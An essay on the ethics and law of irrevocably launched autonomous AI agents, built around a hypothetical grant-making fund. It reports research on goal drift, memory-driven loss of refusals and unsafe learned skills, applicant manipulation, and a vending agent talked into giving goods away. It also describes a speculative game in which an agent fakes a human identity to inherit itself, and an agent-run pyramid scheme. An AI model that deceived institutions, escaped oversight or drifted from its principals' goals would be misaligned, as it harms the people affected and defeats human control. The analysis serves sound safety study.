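Agency law makes one main exception, which section 3.12 calls a power given as security. Suppose a landowner borrows money and gives the lender a power to sell her land if she doesn't repay. The power would be worthless as security if she could revoke it as soon as the lender found a buyer. Under section 3.13 the power therefore survives her attempt to revoke it, and also her death if the debt does, but it ends once someone pays the debt. Sumption requires both an agreement that the authority is irrevocable and an intention that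 it secure an interest of the agent's own. The hope of future commission isn't enough, but a debt for commission already earned may be. The American rule is wider because the power may also protect a third person.

That could help the applicant who has finished repairing the playground and is waiting for his $4,000. When the offer became binding, the launcher could have given a trustworthy person an irrevocable power to pay the applicant from the fund. But this power would end once he was paid, and it couldn't cover the rest of the $60,000, which nobody is owed yet.

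A defender could reply that moral consent need not follow the law of agency. He would then have to explain why the launcher's word on the first day counts for more than her word in month 30, and Dougherty's arguments about ears and lawns make that difficult. He would also have to accept that a launcher who wants the agent stopped is consenting just as much as one who is delighted with it, because consent in this sense reflects only what a launcher once wanted and gives her no say over what happens now.

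### If her consent has ended

Sun holds that an attempt at irrevocable consent is valid only until the person revokes it. In the example Sun uses to explain why, a designer offers a woman a dress to wear at a gala in a year's time. She tries it on and learns everything there is to know about it, but she doesn't know whether she will be pregnant by then or will still like the style. She knows enough to consent, but not enough to consent irrevocably. By contrast, the consent of a patient who agrees to surgery without learning what it involves is invalid from the start.

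Sun's reasoning about information seems to apply to the launcher's money too, although she limits her thesis to consent about the body. The launcher may have known enough to agree to the early grants but not enough to rule out changing her mind. That would explain why only the later grants lack her consent.

Under agency law, a revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. The principal's death also ends the agent's authority, under section 3.07, but only once the agent has notice, so an agent who signs a contract the day after an unreported death still has authority to sign it. Under section 3.09, even if nobody has told the agent anything, his authority ends if circumstances should lead him to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A human grant officer who read the launcher's statement in a newspaper could hardly go on paying grants in the launcher's name.

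Outsiders also get some protection. Under section 3.11, an agent may keep apparent authority for as long as other people reasonably believe that he still acts for the principal. The California Civil Code's *Termination Of Agency* provisions, in their 2010 text, made honest transactions binding on the principal and her heirs if the other party didn't actually know of the revocation or death. If such rules applied to the grant-making agent, an applicant who signed an agreement in month 31 could hold the launcher to it unless the applicant already knew of her statement.

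These rules work because a human agent who ignores them can lose his pay or face a lawsuit. The launcher could paste her statement into the agent's application form, and the model might summarize it accurately, but nothing in the software connects that summary to the payments. So if we say that her consent has ended, the agent spends the next 30 months acting without authority, and nobody can hold it responsible for doing so.

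### Why software is not a legal agent

The comparison with a human agent also fails for a more basic reason. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that only a person can be an agent or a principal in American common law. A person here means anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and owe obligations, including companies and governments but not computer programs. The law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. An employer may escape liability for what an employee does on a "frolic" of his own, but a program's malfunction doesn't relieve its user of liability in this way, even if the user could never have expected it.

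Desai and Riedl (2026) add in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that legal agency begins when both sides agree, and software can't agree to anything. Legal penalties don't deter it either, since it doesn't care about paying damages or going to prison.

Strictly speaking, then, the launcher never gave the agent any authority, so she has none to revoke. The agreements it signed in month 3 were her own acts, performed with a tool. But by month 31 she has publicly disowned the agent and can no longer control it, so it is unclear whether she is still *using* it. This question doesn't arise with a fax machine, because its owner can unplug it.

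Even if the law counted software as a person, the launcher might not count as its principal, because an agent must act under the principal's control. Desai and Riedl quote the Restatement's commentary that the right of control presupposes that the principal can, throughout the relationship, assess the agent's work, instruct him and revoke his authority. DeMott describes *Batzel v. Smith*, an American case in which a woman sued a website operator over an allegedly false message he had posted about her, and also sued a commercial sponsor that had given him $8,000. The judges agreed that the sponsor was not the operator's principal, because their contract gave the sponsor no right to control what he published.

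The launcher of the grant-making agent resembles that sponsor, since she provided money and kept no control. Unlike the sponsor, she may still have a right to instruct the agent, but she can't exercise it. An irrevocable launch is therefore a poor way to authorize anyone, because it removes the control that distinguishes an authorized agent from someone who merely received funding.

### If she let the agent go

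Comparing the launch to the release of an animal avoids these difficulties. A freed bird doesn't fly with its former owner's permission, so the launcher would have no continuing consent to withdraw in month 30, as with a completed gift. Unlike a gift, a release needs no recipient.

In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) use the word "feral" for agents that outlive the people who launched them, after domesticated animals that establish themselves outside human control. Feral animals are often harmful because they are healthy and good at hunting. Hu and Fangting cite an estimate that free-ranging cats kill between 1.3 and 4.0 billion birds a year in the United States. Owners are generally legally responsible for harm their domestic animals cause, but nobody is responsible for harm caused by feral ones. Wild animals belong to nobody until someone captures them.

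This may appeal to a launcher who wants to be free of the agent, but if the agent's money belongs to nobody, whoever gets hold of it may keep it. An applicant who found the right phrases to make the agent hand over all $60,000 would look more like a hunter than a thief. Hu and Fangting expect people to hunt ownerless agents for reward. Neither the launcher nor her donors can have wanted the money to be open to anyone who could take it.

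Releasing something doesn't make what it does afterwards legitimate. The launcher's consent may explain why she can't complain about losing her money, but not why a rejected applicant should accept a biased decision. When an owner releases a python, her consent doesn't count as a defense of what it does. People ask whether she should have released it, and abandoning a domestic animal is often a crime.

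### Agents whose principals die

A human agent would lose his authority once he learned that the person he acted for had died, but a blockchain doesn't register the death of a private key's owner. Hu and Fangting explore what might follow through speculative design, a method that uses invented objects from possible futures to start discussion. Their invented object is a draft technical standard for Ethereum, ERC-42424, dated February 20, 2035, which requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. They tested the idea as a game in which a blue team designs rules and a red team attacks them, and they played both teams in dialogue with language models.

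The blue team starts with an agent that pays its own bills and sends its owner the surplus. The red team waits until the owner dies or loses the key, and the agent keeps running. The blue team then introduces the standard, which gives the heir a limited time to claim the agent after proof of the owner's death. If no heir claims it, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a common pool.

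The red team attacks the proof of death. Thieves can take agents from living owners by forging death certificates, and if a real certificate is suppressed, a dead owner's agents keep working for whoever has the key. Worse, an heir now has a reason to kill the owner. The blue team responds by requiring several independent witnesses who would lose money by lying, and a waiting period in which an owner wrongly declared dead can show that she is alive. In the last move, the agent hires people to pass identity checks for it, uses them to create a fake human identity, and names that identity as its heir, which lets it inherit itself with valid paperwork.

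Hu and Fangting mainly find that the game never settles, because every stronger check makes a verified human identity more valuable and so more worth faking. The standard also binds only people who choose to adopt it. Hu and Fangting leave open whether this makes it futile, since laws can also be useful even though some people refuse to obey them.

The game is good for finding ways a rule could fail, but it can't show how likely they are. The last move assumes an agent that can deceive several institutions at once, far more than the grant-making agent needs to do. Hu and Fangting also say such agents have no kill switch, but they acknowledge that token issuers could freeze an agent's money and other services could refuse to deal with it.

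An heir couldn't stop the agent either. The launcher kept no password or key to control it, so her daughter would have none to inherit. The daughter could object to the agent's decisions, as her mother did, but the agent would go on making them.

Hu and Fangting point out that an agent which runs out of money only freezes, and that anyone who tops up its wallet, even decades later, can revive it. If a stranger sent the grant-making agent $10,000 after its launcher had died, it would be odd to trace its new grants to her consent, because the stranger would have made a fresh decision to run it.

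### What her statement changes

The launcher's statement does change who may be blamed. Sun distinguishes whether an act is permissible from whether the person who does it deserves blame. Someone who acts on invalid consent acts impermissibly, but he may be blameless if he had good reason to think the consent was valid. This can excuse a machine owner who unknowingly hosts the agent in a sealed enclave, but not a donor who has read the launcher's statement and sends another $5,000 to keep the agent running, at least if he claims to be carrying out her wishes.

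The launcher deserves some credit for speaking up, particularly if she warns honest applicants that the agent has become biased. But she can't blame the software for its later decisions, and she can no longer prevent them. An applicant it unfairly rejects in month 31 is no better off than one it rejected in month 29. The agent also keeps spending the launcher's money as fast as before.

If withdrawing consent protects nobody, the launcher has to take the possibility of withdrawal into account before she launches. Take the earlier illustrative figure of a 1 percent chance each month that she will acquire a good reason to withdraw, and suppose that she then does so at once. Of the 60 months that the agent's money lasts, the number that it can be expected to run after her consent has ended is

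60 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁶⁰) ≈ 15.

Any realistic figure would leave some months in which the agent runs against her will. She can foresee this at launch, so she is partly choosing to impose those months on herself and on everyone who deals with the agent. Her consent to the earlier months can't justify imposing the later ones. That needs a separate justification, such as the greater trust that applicants place in an agent she can't interfere with. She would also have to explain why this required 60 months, when ending the agent's run after 12 would have kept any period without her consent to less than a year.

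## Can a launcher know enough to consent to an agent that changes?

The grant-making agent may change after launch. Its launcher agreed on the first day to a program that judged applications in a certain way, and by month 30 it may judge them differently. Her consent could then be faulty even if she never withdraws it, because she may not have known what she was agreeing to.

### What she would need to know

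People usually count consent as informed when a competent person has the important facts, understands them and agrees freely. Under the Nuremberg Code, the subject of a medical experiment should know its nature, duration, purpose and method, and the hazards he can reasonably expect. The launcher knows her agent's purpose, but she doesn't know how long it will run, since that depends on grants and donations, and she can only guess at the hazards.

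How much a person needs to know to consent depends on the stakes. Sun points out that a surgeon's patient needs to know more than a hairdresser's customer. The same act has higher stakes when the person can't withdraw later. A shopper may buy a sweater without much thought if the store takes returns, but if all sales are final she will probably check the fit and read the care instructions first.

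Sun suggests that irrevocable consent is informed only if a person knows about every future situation in which it will apply and agrees in advance to give up the decision in all of them. She doesn't think this is hopeless. Jessica, whose boyfriend pushed her off the cliff, could have watched dozens of videos of canyon swings and talked to people who were glad that somebody had pushed them. She might then have known enough about canyon swinging, but she would still have lacked knowledge about herself, because people don't fully feel fear until the moment comes and tend to underestimate it when calm.

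A launcher is less able to know what she is consenting to than a patient or Jessica, because nobody can tell her what her agent will be like in year eight. A doctor can tell a patient most of what she needs to know about an operation, and Jessica could find out how she would feel on the cliff, though only she could do so.

The demand for knowledge of every future situation is too strict if taken literally, because nobody could then knowingly have a child or give away a house. Sun doesn't apply her thesis to property, but a weaker version still seems right there: a person needs to know more if a choice could turn out very badly and she can't undo it for a long time. A launcher who can spare $120,000 may need only a rough idea of what might happen to the money.

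A launcher will find it harder to form even a rough idea of what they are consenting to if the agent changes. In Sun's example of a dress for a gala a year away, the woman may change but the dress stays the same. An adaptive agent changes too, so a launcher could know everything about it at launch and still not know what it will be like later.

### How an agent can change after launch

An agent drifts when its behavior changes after launch in ways the launcher did not choose. Drift has at least seven sources, and the launcher can find out much more about some than about others.

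| Source of drift | How it might affect the grant-making agent | What the launcher could know on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulated memory | It saves notes on past grants and consults them when it reads new applications | How it stores and finds notes, but not what they will contain |
| Replaced models or tools | Its compute network drops the model she chose, and the agent moves to another | Which parts it may replace, but not how the replacements will behave |
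| Self-edited instructions or code | It rewrites its selection rules after a project fails | Whether it may edit itself, and which tests an edit must pass |
| Retraining | It adjusts its model's weights using the results of earlier grants | The training method, but not the weights that will result |
| Copies that diverge | Two copies start out identical and then read different applications | Their starting point, and the maximum number if the code sets one |
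| Manipulation by others | Applicants plant false claims in their applications | Who can send it text, and today's tricks, but not future ones |
| A changed world | Prices rise, or applicants learn which phrases win | The whole code, and that the world will change, but not how |

The launcher can write code that doesn't allow the agent to be replaced, retrained or copied, or to edit itself. Strangers could still manipulate the agent as long as it reads what they write, and the world around it will change regardless of its code.

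The bias that troubled her in month 30 might have arisen only because the applicants changed, with the model still scoring every application exactly as it would have on the first day.

Self-editing is harder to predict from the code. Qu and colleagues describe a loop in which an agent proposes a change to itself, tests it, adopts it and reverses it if results get worse. They regard reliable self-modification as an open problem, partly because an agent can get worse at things it used to do well while trying to improve itself. The launcher could inspect the loop before launch. But the loop tracks measures such as profits, failures and bans, so an edit that made the agent less fair could pass if the agent still paid out grants on time.

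Drift has already caused trouble outside the laboratory. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found drift in 56 of the 695 incidents it analyzed. Less autonomous agents were involved in 43 of the 56, and their drift most often came from what they had retained from earlier exchanges. In one of the more autonomous cases, a Claude agent from the AI company Anthropic ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers repeatedly talked it into lowering prices and giving away goods. It eventually set prices to zero and bought a live fish, and the business went broke.

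A collection of incidents can't show how common drift is, because it leaves out the agents that behaved well. But *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* also notes that in such cases the agent treated the original permission as lasting longer or covering more, though the user had granted nothing new. An agent could stretch its launcher's consent in the same way without her knowing.

### Do agents keep to their goals?

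The first experiments on whether agents drift from their goals used fairly weak models. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. Each was given a goal, such as minimizing carbon emissions, and then received news articles and emails that favored a competing goal, such as profit, but never directly told it to change its own. The researchers compared the share of its budget that each agent invested in line with its goal under this pressure and without it. A drift score of 0 meant no loss, and 1 was the maximum.

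All four models drifted. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions. Telling the models to pursue only the assigned goal and ignore the other reduced drift a lot. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the hardest setting. The researchers also found that as the record of earlier steps grew longer, the models became more likely to continue whatever pattern it contained.

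Newer models drift much less under this pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading test with later models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted over 30 simulated quarters.

The researchers then had the models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued to stray from the assigned goal, while both versions of GPT-5 tested returned to it. In a longer and harder task, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Some of the other models recognized the correct goal and put new money into the right stocks, but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited.

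If an agent that will run for ten years switches to a better model in year four, the new model starts with notes that the old one wrote, and it may continue the old one's mistakes. A launcher who assumed that upgrades would correct early drift could be wrong.

The evidence has limits. Menon and colleagues ran each stock-trading experiment only ten times and always gave the agent a clear choice between two goals, whereas a grant-maker must weigh many considerations. In a second simulation, where agents prioritized emergency room patients, most models recovered much better. Newer models have replaced the ones in the study and may do better still.

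### How predictable is a single agent?

A launcher doesn't need to know exactly what her agent will do if tests can show her how it tends to behave. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), which studied agents that go beyond what the user authorized, gives some evidence that tests can do this. It ran each task four times. On tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83 to 86 percent of runs on average, so anyone who tried such a task a few times before launch would probably have noticed.

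Long runs look less predictable. In *ReLiveGym*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents based on eight language models carry out tasks over several simulated weeks, such as watching recorded news and alerting the user before a market price moved. They then worked out how much of the variation in scores came from the model, from the way the agent decided when to act, and from chance differences between runs of the same set-up. On every task, chance accounted for the largest share of the variation among the five strongest models.

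Some of these differences came from habits that lasted through a whole run. One agent might repeatedly sleep too long, forget its instructions or run out of money, while an identical one did not. The scores measure performance, not harm, but a launcher who had watched one copy do well for a month would still know less than she thought about the copy she launched.

An agent's behavior may also depend on the other agents around it. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents into each of five copies of a simulated town for 15 days, with the same roles, rules and starting resources. Where every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, all ten survived and committed no recorded crimes. Where every agent ran on Grok 4.1 Fast, all ten died within four days. In a town with four models, three agents survived, and some agents behaved differently than agents running the same model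 did in a single-model town.

In this simulation, repeated runs of the same set-up had broadly similar outcomes, which seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' result. Both results may hold, because whether a town collapses is a much coarser measure than how well one agent times its alerts. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which built the simulation. Dying in the simulation also has no close equivalent for a grant fund. But the result about mixed towns still matters to the launcher, because if she tests the agent only on applications that people wrote, she won't learn how it treats applications from other people's agents.

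### What happens when agents learn from experience?

The experiments on goals mostly put pressure on agents from outside, but an agent that learns can also become less safe through ordinary work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B three rounds of ordinary programming problems, and the agent saved strategies from its attempts to memory. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4 percent to 54.4 percent, although nobody had altered the model itself. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories only as references, the rate rose only to 66.9 percent.

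They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service with a different model and tested it on ten questions after every ten rounds. Its behavior stayed stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. Shortly before the collapse, according to the logs, the agent had approved an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. The grant-making agent could learn something similar from a grateful applicant.

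Retraining had a more gradual effect. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on their own output became less safe as training went on, even when that output contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards recovered only part of the loss.

These experiments show that harmful learning is possible and sometimes severe, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. The customer service test used only ten questions. In another test, the researchers wrote past experiences for the agents by hand to see whether the agents would follow a bad lesson. *Your Agent May Misevolve* dates from 2025, so its exact figures are weak evidence about current models.

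*Practice Makes Unsafe*, a later study by Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), tested four agent programs with several methods for turning past work into "skills", written procedures the agent can reuse. Each series began with 18 tasks, half of them malicious. The researchers then erased everything but the saved skills and gave the agent three harmless tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and method produced unsafe skills, and 15 of those combinations did harm during the harmless tasks.

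Most of the harm came from the malicious tasks. When Mao and colleagues replaced them with harmless ones, the average rate of harm at the end fell from 13.1 to 1.5 percent. But in two combinations that they examined more closely, three malicious tasks were enough to raise the rate from 16.0 to 35.3 percent, and six more raised it only to 41.3 percent.

That is a problem for an agent that takes applications from the public, since some applicants will try to trick it, perhaps in its first week. All the agents in the study ran on one model, MiniMax-M2.7, so other models may do better or worse. Automatic checks also helped. On one agent program, a system that inspected skills when the agent wrote them and again before it reused them cut harm from 21.3 to 4.0 percent, but it also made the agent less useful on later tasks. A launcher could install such a system before giving up control, but she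 couldn't update it when people found ways around it.

### A one percent chance each month

No study gives the monthly chance that a grant-making agent will go wrong, so any figure has to be invented. Suppose it is 1 percent. More exactly, suppose that at the start of each month there is a 1 percent chance that the agent, if it hasn't already changed, undergoes a harmful change that never reverses. The probability that this has happened by month *n* is

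1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is 11 percent after 12 months and 70 percent after 120.

If donations cover the grants, the agent's money lasts the full 120 months. With no power to stop it, the number of months in which it can be expected to behave harmfully is

120 − (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹²⁰) ≈ 51.

If someone instead halts the agent at the end of the month in which it changes, there can be at most one harmful month, and the expected number is about 0.7. The power to stop the agent does not make a harmful change less likely, but it shortens the harm from any change that does occur from an average of about 72 months to at most one.

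This assumes that the chance is the same every month, regardless of what happened earlier. The sudden collapse in Shao and colleagues' customer service test fits the assumption of a single lasting change fairly well, but the gradual decline during retraining does not. The calculation also treats all harmful months as equally bad. The figure of 0.7 assumes that somebody notices the change within a month. If it always took six months to notice the change and halt the agent, the expected number of harmful months would be about 4.2, still far below 51.

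The monthly chance of a harmful change matters most. If it were 0.1 percent, the probability of such a change within 120 months would fall from 70 to 11 percent, and the expected number of harmful months if no one could stop the agent would fall from 51 to 7. A launcher who could show that her agent was this reliable would have a much better case.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) includes a similar calculation for an agent that loses 1 percent of its remaining compliance with safety rules in each generation of changes. After 50 generations, it has lost about 40 percent of its original compliance. Neither this 1 percent nor the one in the grant-making example is a measurement. The arithmetic is almost the same, but this agent's decline is certain and gradual, whereas the grant-making agent either changes or doesn't.

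The launcher may change too. If she has her own independent 1 percent chance each month of gaining a good reason to withdraw, the probability that neither she nor the agent has changed is 55 percent by month 30 and 9 percent by month 120.

She could try to estimate the agent's true monthly chance of a harmful change by testing copies of it. To be 95 percent confident that the chance is no higher than 1 percent, she would need about 298 months of testing without a harmful change. Twenty-five copies could complete that in a year, but at $1,000 a month each, the testing would cost $298,000, more than twice what she put into the fund.

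Simulation is far cheaper. Jin and colleagues skipped some stronger models if cheaper ones already cost $20 for a single run of several simulated weeks. But the recorded news and prices in their tests stay the same whatever the agent does, whereas real applicants adapt to it.

### Consent to a range of outcomes

A defender of the launch could say that the launcher didn't need to foresee each decision, because she consented to a range of them. Biobanks, which store blood and tissue for research, rely on a similar idea. When someone gives a blood sample, nobody can list the studies scientists will want to do with it in twenty years. Many biobanks therefore ask for broad consent, in which the donor agrees to a general kind of use, such as health research, without approving each study.

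The usual defense of broad consent to biobank research depends on continuing safeguards. Typically, an ethics committee reviews what researchers propose to do, and donors can withdraw their samples from future use as long as the biobank can still identify them. An irrevocable launch has neither safeguard. The agent also makes the choices that the launcher is supposed to have approved in general, whereas scientists choose which studies to do with a blood sample.

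Broad consent remains valid without renewal only if something else keeps the agent within the range the launcher agreed to. A smart contract could do this for money. Suppose the launcher keeps the $120,000 in a contract that never releases more than $4,000 a month, whatever the agent requests. She then knows on the first day that the original fund will last at least 30 months, even if an applicant tricks the agent. But no such contract can check whether the agent chose fairly among the applicants.

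The launcher might also say that she consented to a process, as someone who enters a lottery accepts whatever number comes up. The comparison works for a program with fixed and known odds, but an adaptive agent's odds may change after launch. She could answer that she accepts this too, knowing she can't predict what the agent will become.

This answer seems good enough when the launcher is risking her own money. Adults can knowingly risk money they can afford to lose, even when nobody can measure the risk. It would be a poor answer if the agent controlled her insulin pump. It also covers only risks to the launcher, who at least had the chance to think about them.

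### Renewed consent

Another approach from medical research is dynamic consent, in which participants use a website or app that tells them about new studies and lets them change their choices over the years. This would address both of the launcher's problems, because she could review the agent's recent behavior and the changes in her own situation before deciding about the next year.

Dynamic consent can't work after an irrevocable launch, because it requires that a refusal have some effect. The agent could send the launcher a yearly report and ask whether she still approves. If it carried on whatever she replied, her answer would be feedback rather than consent. If it stopped unless she said yes, she would still have the power to stop it, so the launch would not be irrevocable.

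### Frozen code

A launcher who can't renew her consent could try to make renewal unnecessary by preventing the agent from changing. She could fix its model, instructions and tools, and forbid it to retrain or copy itself. She would then know much more about what she was agreeing to, and she wouldn't have to do anything later to keep it that way. Of these replies, only freezing the agent loses nothing when renewal is impossible.

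Frozen software, however, can't fix its own mistakes or adapt to changes in outside services. If repair costs rise by 3 percent a year, a playground repair that costs $1,500 now will cost about $2,000 in ten years, and a fixed grant limit that is generous today may be too low by then.

Freezing the model isn't enough to keep an agent from changing if it still has a memory. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) treats an agent as self-evolving even when its model stays fixed, because it keeps collecting and using experience. The launcher could limit the agent's memory to a list of past payments, so that it doesn't pay for the same playground twice. This would prevent it from learning bad lessons from grateful applicants, but also from learning good ones.

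Frozen code may also be easier to manipulate. The agent's model is already public. If the launcher publishes the rest of the code to win applicants' trust, a dishonest applicant can test thousands of applications on a private copy of the agent until one wins, then submit only that one. Because the agent's code never changes, a trick that works in month 3 will probably still work in month 100.

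## Can the launcher consent for the people the agent affects?

Suppose the consent given by the launcher of the grant-making agent has none of the problems described so far. She knows how the agent will behave, nobody pressed her, and she never changes her mind. In month 30 the agent pays volunteers $4,000 to turn an empty lot into a garden, and the garden's drainage sends rainwater into the cellar next door. Because she consented, she can't complain about the $4,000, but the man next door can still complain about his cellar because she had no right to waive his claim.

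Suppose a thief had launched an identical agent with money stolen from her, and the same cellar had flooded. She would then have a complaint too, but the neighbor's would be the same as before. Her consent, however well informed, doesn't change what anyone owes him.

One person can sometimes consent for another, as when a parent agrees to a child's operation. But this requires a relationship that gives one person authority over the other's affairs, and the launcher has no such relationship with the people who live near the projects she pays for.

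### Who else bears the risk?

Some of the people at risk have agreed to some of the risks. An applicant who fills in the agent's form accepts that the agent may turn him down, but not that it will favor applicants who know the right phrases. Someone who buys an agent's coin, as the buyers of Spore.fun's coins did, accepts that the price may fall, but not that the agent will cheat her.

Agreeing to rent out a computer does not mean consenting to whatever a sealed job does on it. Marino and Juels (2026) point out in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* that well-meaning suppliers of computing may not realize that their customer is an AI agent. Some may sell through a smart contract that gives them no control over who buys.

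Bystanders such as the man with the flooded cellar have not agreed to anything and may never have heard of the agent. Others could not have agreed because they weren't born when it was launched. If donations keep the agent running for its full 120 months, a child born in month 12 will be nine by the end, and could by then have been hurt falling off a climbing frame that the agent paid for. Applicants and coin buyers can at least stop dealing with an agent they distrust, but the neighbor would have to move house to get away from it.

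### How cryptocurrency adds to the risk

Marino and Juels attribute the danger of giving agents cryptocurrency to four properties of blockchains: sovereignty (no bank or government stands between the agent and its money), immutability, pseudonymity (addresses don't reveal their owners' names) and trustless transactions (strangers can trade because a smart contract guarantees payment).

They expect harm in three ways. People may be unable to prevent or undo what an agent does (which they label autonomy), to find out which agent did it (anonymity), or to keep it from hiring help (automaticity). In their main example, someone tells an agent to increase its holdings, and it sets up a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. Investigators struggle to trace the scheme to the agent, and the contract can keep attracting victims even if somebody shuts the agent down. The agent might also put some of the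 proceeds into another contract that automatically rewards anyone who commits a particular crime. The criminal may never learn that the employer was a program.

An honest agent can also cause lasting harm, because a contract with a careless mistake is as permanent as a fraudulent one. The earlier estimates of how long the launcher's money will last therefore show only how long her agent can run, not how long it can hurt people. A faulty contract for collecting donations that the agent writes in its last month will stay on the chain after the money is gone.

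Marino and Juels describe what could happen and don't estimate how likely it is. They also overstate their case when they write that nobody can ever freeze a blockchain account, since elsewhere they acknowledge token freezes and the reversal on Ethereum. Their advice matters more for the launcher. They recommend spending limits, off switches for contracts that agents write, and tests of how an agent behaves with money, which they note often have to be in place before the agent gets access to a blockchain. After an irrevocable launch, the people the agent affects have only the protection the launcher chose for them beforehand.

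### Why not ask everyone?

If the launcher can't consent for her neighbors, she could try to get consent from each of them. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains why nobody can live by a rule that requires consent from everyone put at risk. Anyone in a town could stop anyone else from driving there, since each driver slightly raises everyone's risk of being killed. Anyone could also stop a neighbor from heating a house with coal.

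Robert Nozick raised a related problem for theories of rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If killing someone violates his rights, how small a chance of killing him also does? Nozick argued that on the traditional view even stealing a pin violates a right, so a theory that counts the smallest harms has no obvious reason to ignore small chances of harm. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers both a threshold below which risks don't violate rights and the alternative of no longer treating rights as absolute. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, proposes a balance in which people have a right not to be put at risk of relevant harm without sufficient reason, and also a limited right to do things that put others at risk.

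A rule that instead allows whatever does more good than harm overall may let a few people be harmed for everyone else's benefit. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. A repairman could stop it, but he would have a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion. Or the factory could release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1 percent chance of dying. On average, 0.9 people die if the repairman goes in and ten if he doesn't, so sending him does less harm overall. Hansson argues that a rational person could still refuse to send him. Sending him would be much easier to defend if he volunteered, but his manager can't volunteer for him.

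Hansson's own rule is that nobody should have to bear a risk unless it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving can pass, because the people who put me at risk let me do the same to them, and we all get to travel. It is less clear that a practice of launching unstoppable agents would pass. The man with the flooded cellar might benefit from one of the agent's gardens or win a grant. But he could get most of those benefits from agents that someone can stop, and Hansson's rule doesn't specify whether a system must be better for him than that alternative or only better than having no agents at all.

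### What could each person reject?

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism makes the comparison with alternatives explicit. Endörfer (2025) summarizes it in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. An act is wrong if it would break any set of general principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them as individuals, so many small complaints can't combine to outweigh one large one. It is also unreasonable to reject a principle if every alternative would burden someone else much more. So it would be wrong to kill one man to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, because his complaint is far stronger than any one of theirs.

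Contractualists disagree about how to count a risk. Endörfer uses the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from an airplane. Ten million people like him live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury, so we should expect about ten injuries. *Ex ante* contractualists, including Aaron James, Johann Frick and Rahul Kumar, consider the tiny risk each person faces beforehand, which nobody could reasonably refuse if flying brings others large benefits. *Ex post* contractualists, including Sophia Reibetanz, count the injury in full, because somebody will almost certainly suffer it. Rüger criticizes Frick's version of the *ex ante* view and prefers an amended *ex post* approach. Elizabeth Ashford worries that *ex post* contractualism would forbid far too much, including flying.

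Endörfer thinks that compensation can make *ex post* contractualism less restrictive, and that the *ex ante* view can't explain why Jeb should be compensated in full. If losing an arm is as bad as losing $1 million (an invented figure), a one-in-a-million risk of losing it is about as bad as losing $1. So if only the risk counts, Jeb seems to be owed about $1 rather than $1 million.

The launcher's fund alone is unlikely to seriously injure anyone. If 500 people live near its projects and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of serious injury because the agent misbehaves, the expected number of injuries is 0.005. But contractualists assess principles that everyone may follow, and if 2,000 people launched similar funds, the expected number would be ten, about the same as for the airplanes.

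Kumar would permit flying on two conditions, that airlines take proper care and that anyone hurt has a claim to compensation. The launcher could partly meet the second condition by setting aside some of her $120,000 for people the agent harms and having a human decide their claims. Proper care is harder because she can't stop the agent when she learns of a fault, whereas an airline that learns of loose parts can ground its planes until it has fixed them.

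A defender could reply that giving up the off switch protects the playground applicant, who fears losing his $4,000. He has a real complaint against a principle that requires every agent to have an off switch, but it seems weaker than the complaint of someone the agent seriously injures, especially if other designs could protect the applicant. On the *ex ante* view, though, his complaint could still outweigh that of someone who faces a small enough risk of injury.

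If the risk to the neighbors is small enough, launching the agent may wrong none of them. But that would depend on the size of the risk and what the neighbors get in return, not on whether the launcher consented.

### A vote of token holders

Some agents have a coin whose owners vote on the project's rules. Suppose the grant-making agent had sold a million such coins, and holders of 600,000 voted to let it run without an off switch. Those holders would have consented, and perhaps the minority would be bound too if they bought their coins knowing that a majority could decide. But the man next door owns no coins. If he had to buy some to get a vote, he would be paying for a say in his own safety, and anyone with more money could outvote him. Turnout may also be low, as it was in the vote on the DAO.

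Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, give a reason to think such a vote leaves out the people who matter most. They begin with Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 residents threw rocks at self-driving cars Google was testing and slashed the cars' tires. One resident, whose ten-year-old son had nearly been hit by a car, complained that he didn't want to be the company's "real-world mistake". State officials and companies had made the decision without having to consult the people who would share the streets with the cars.

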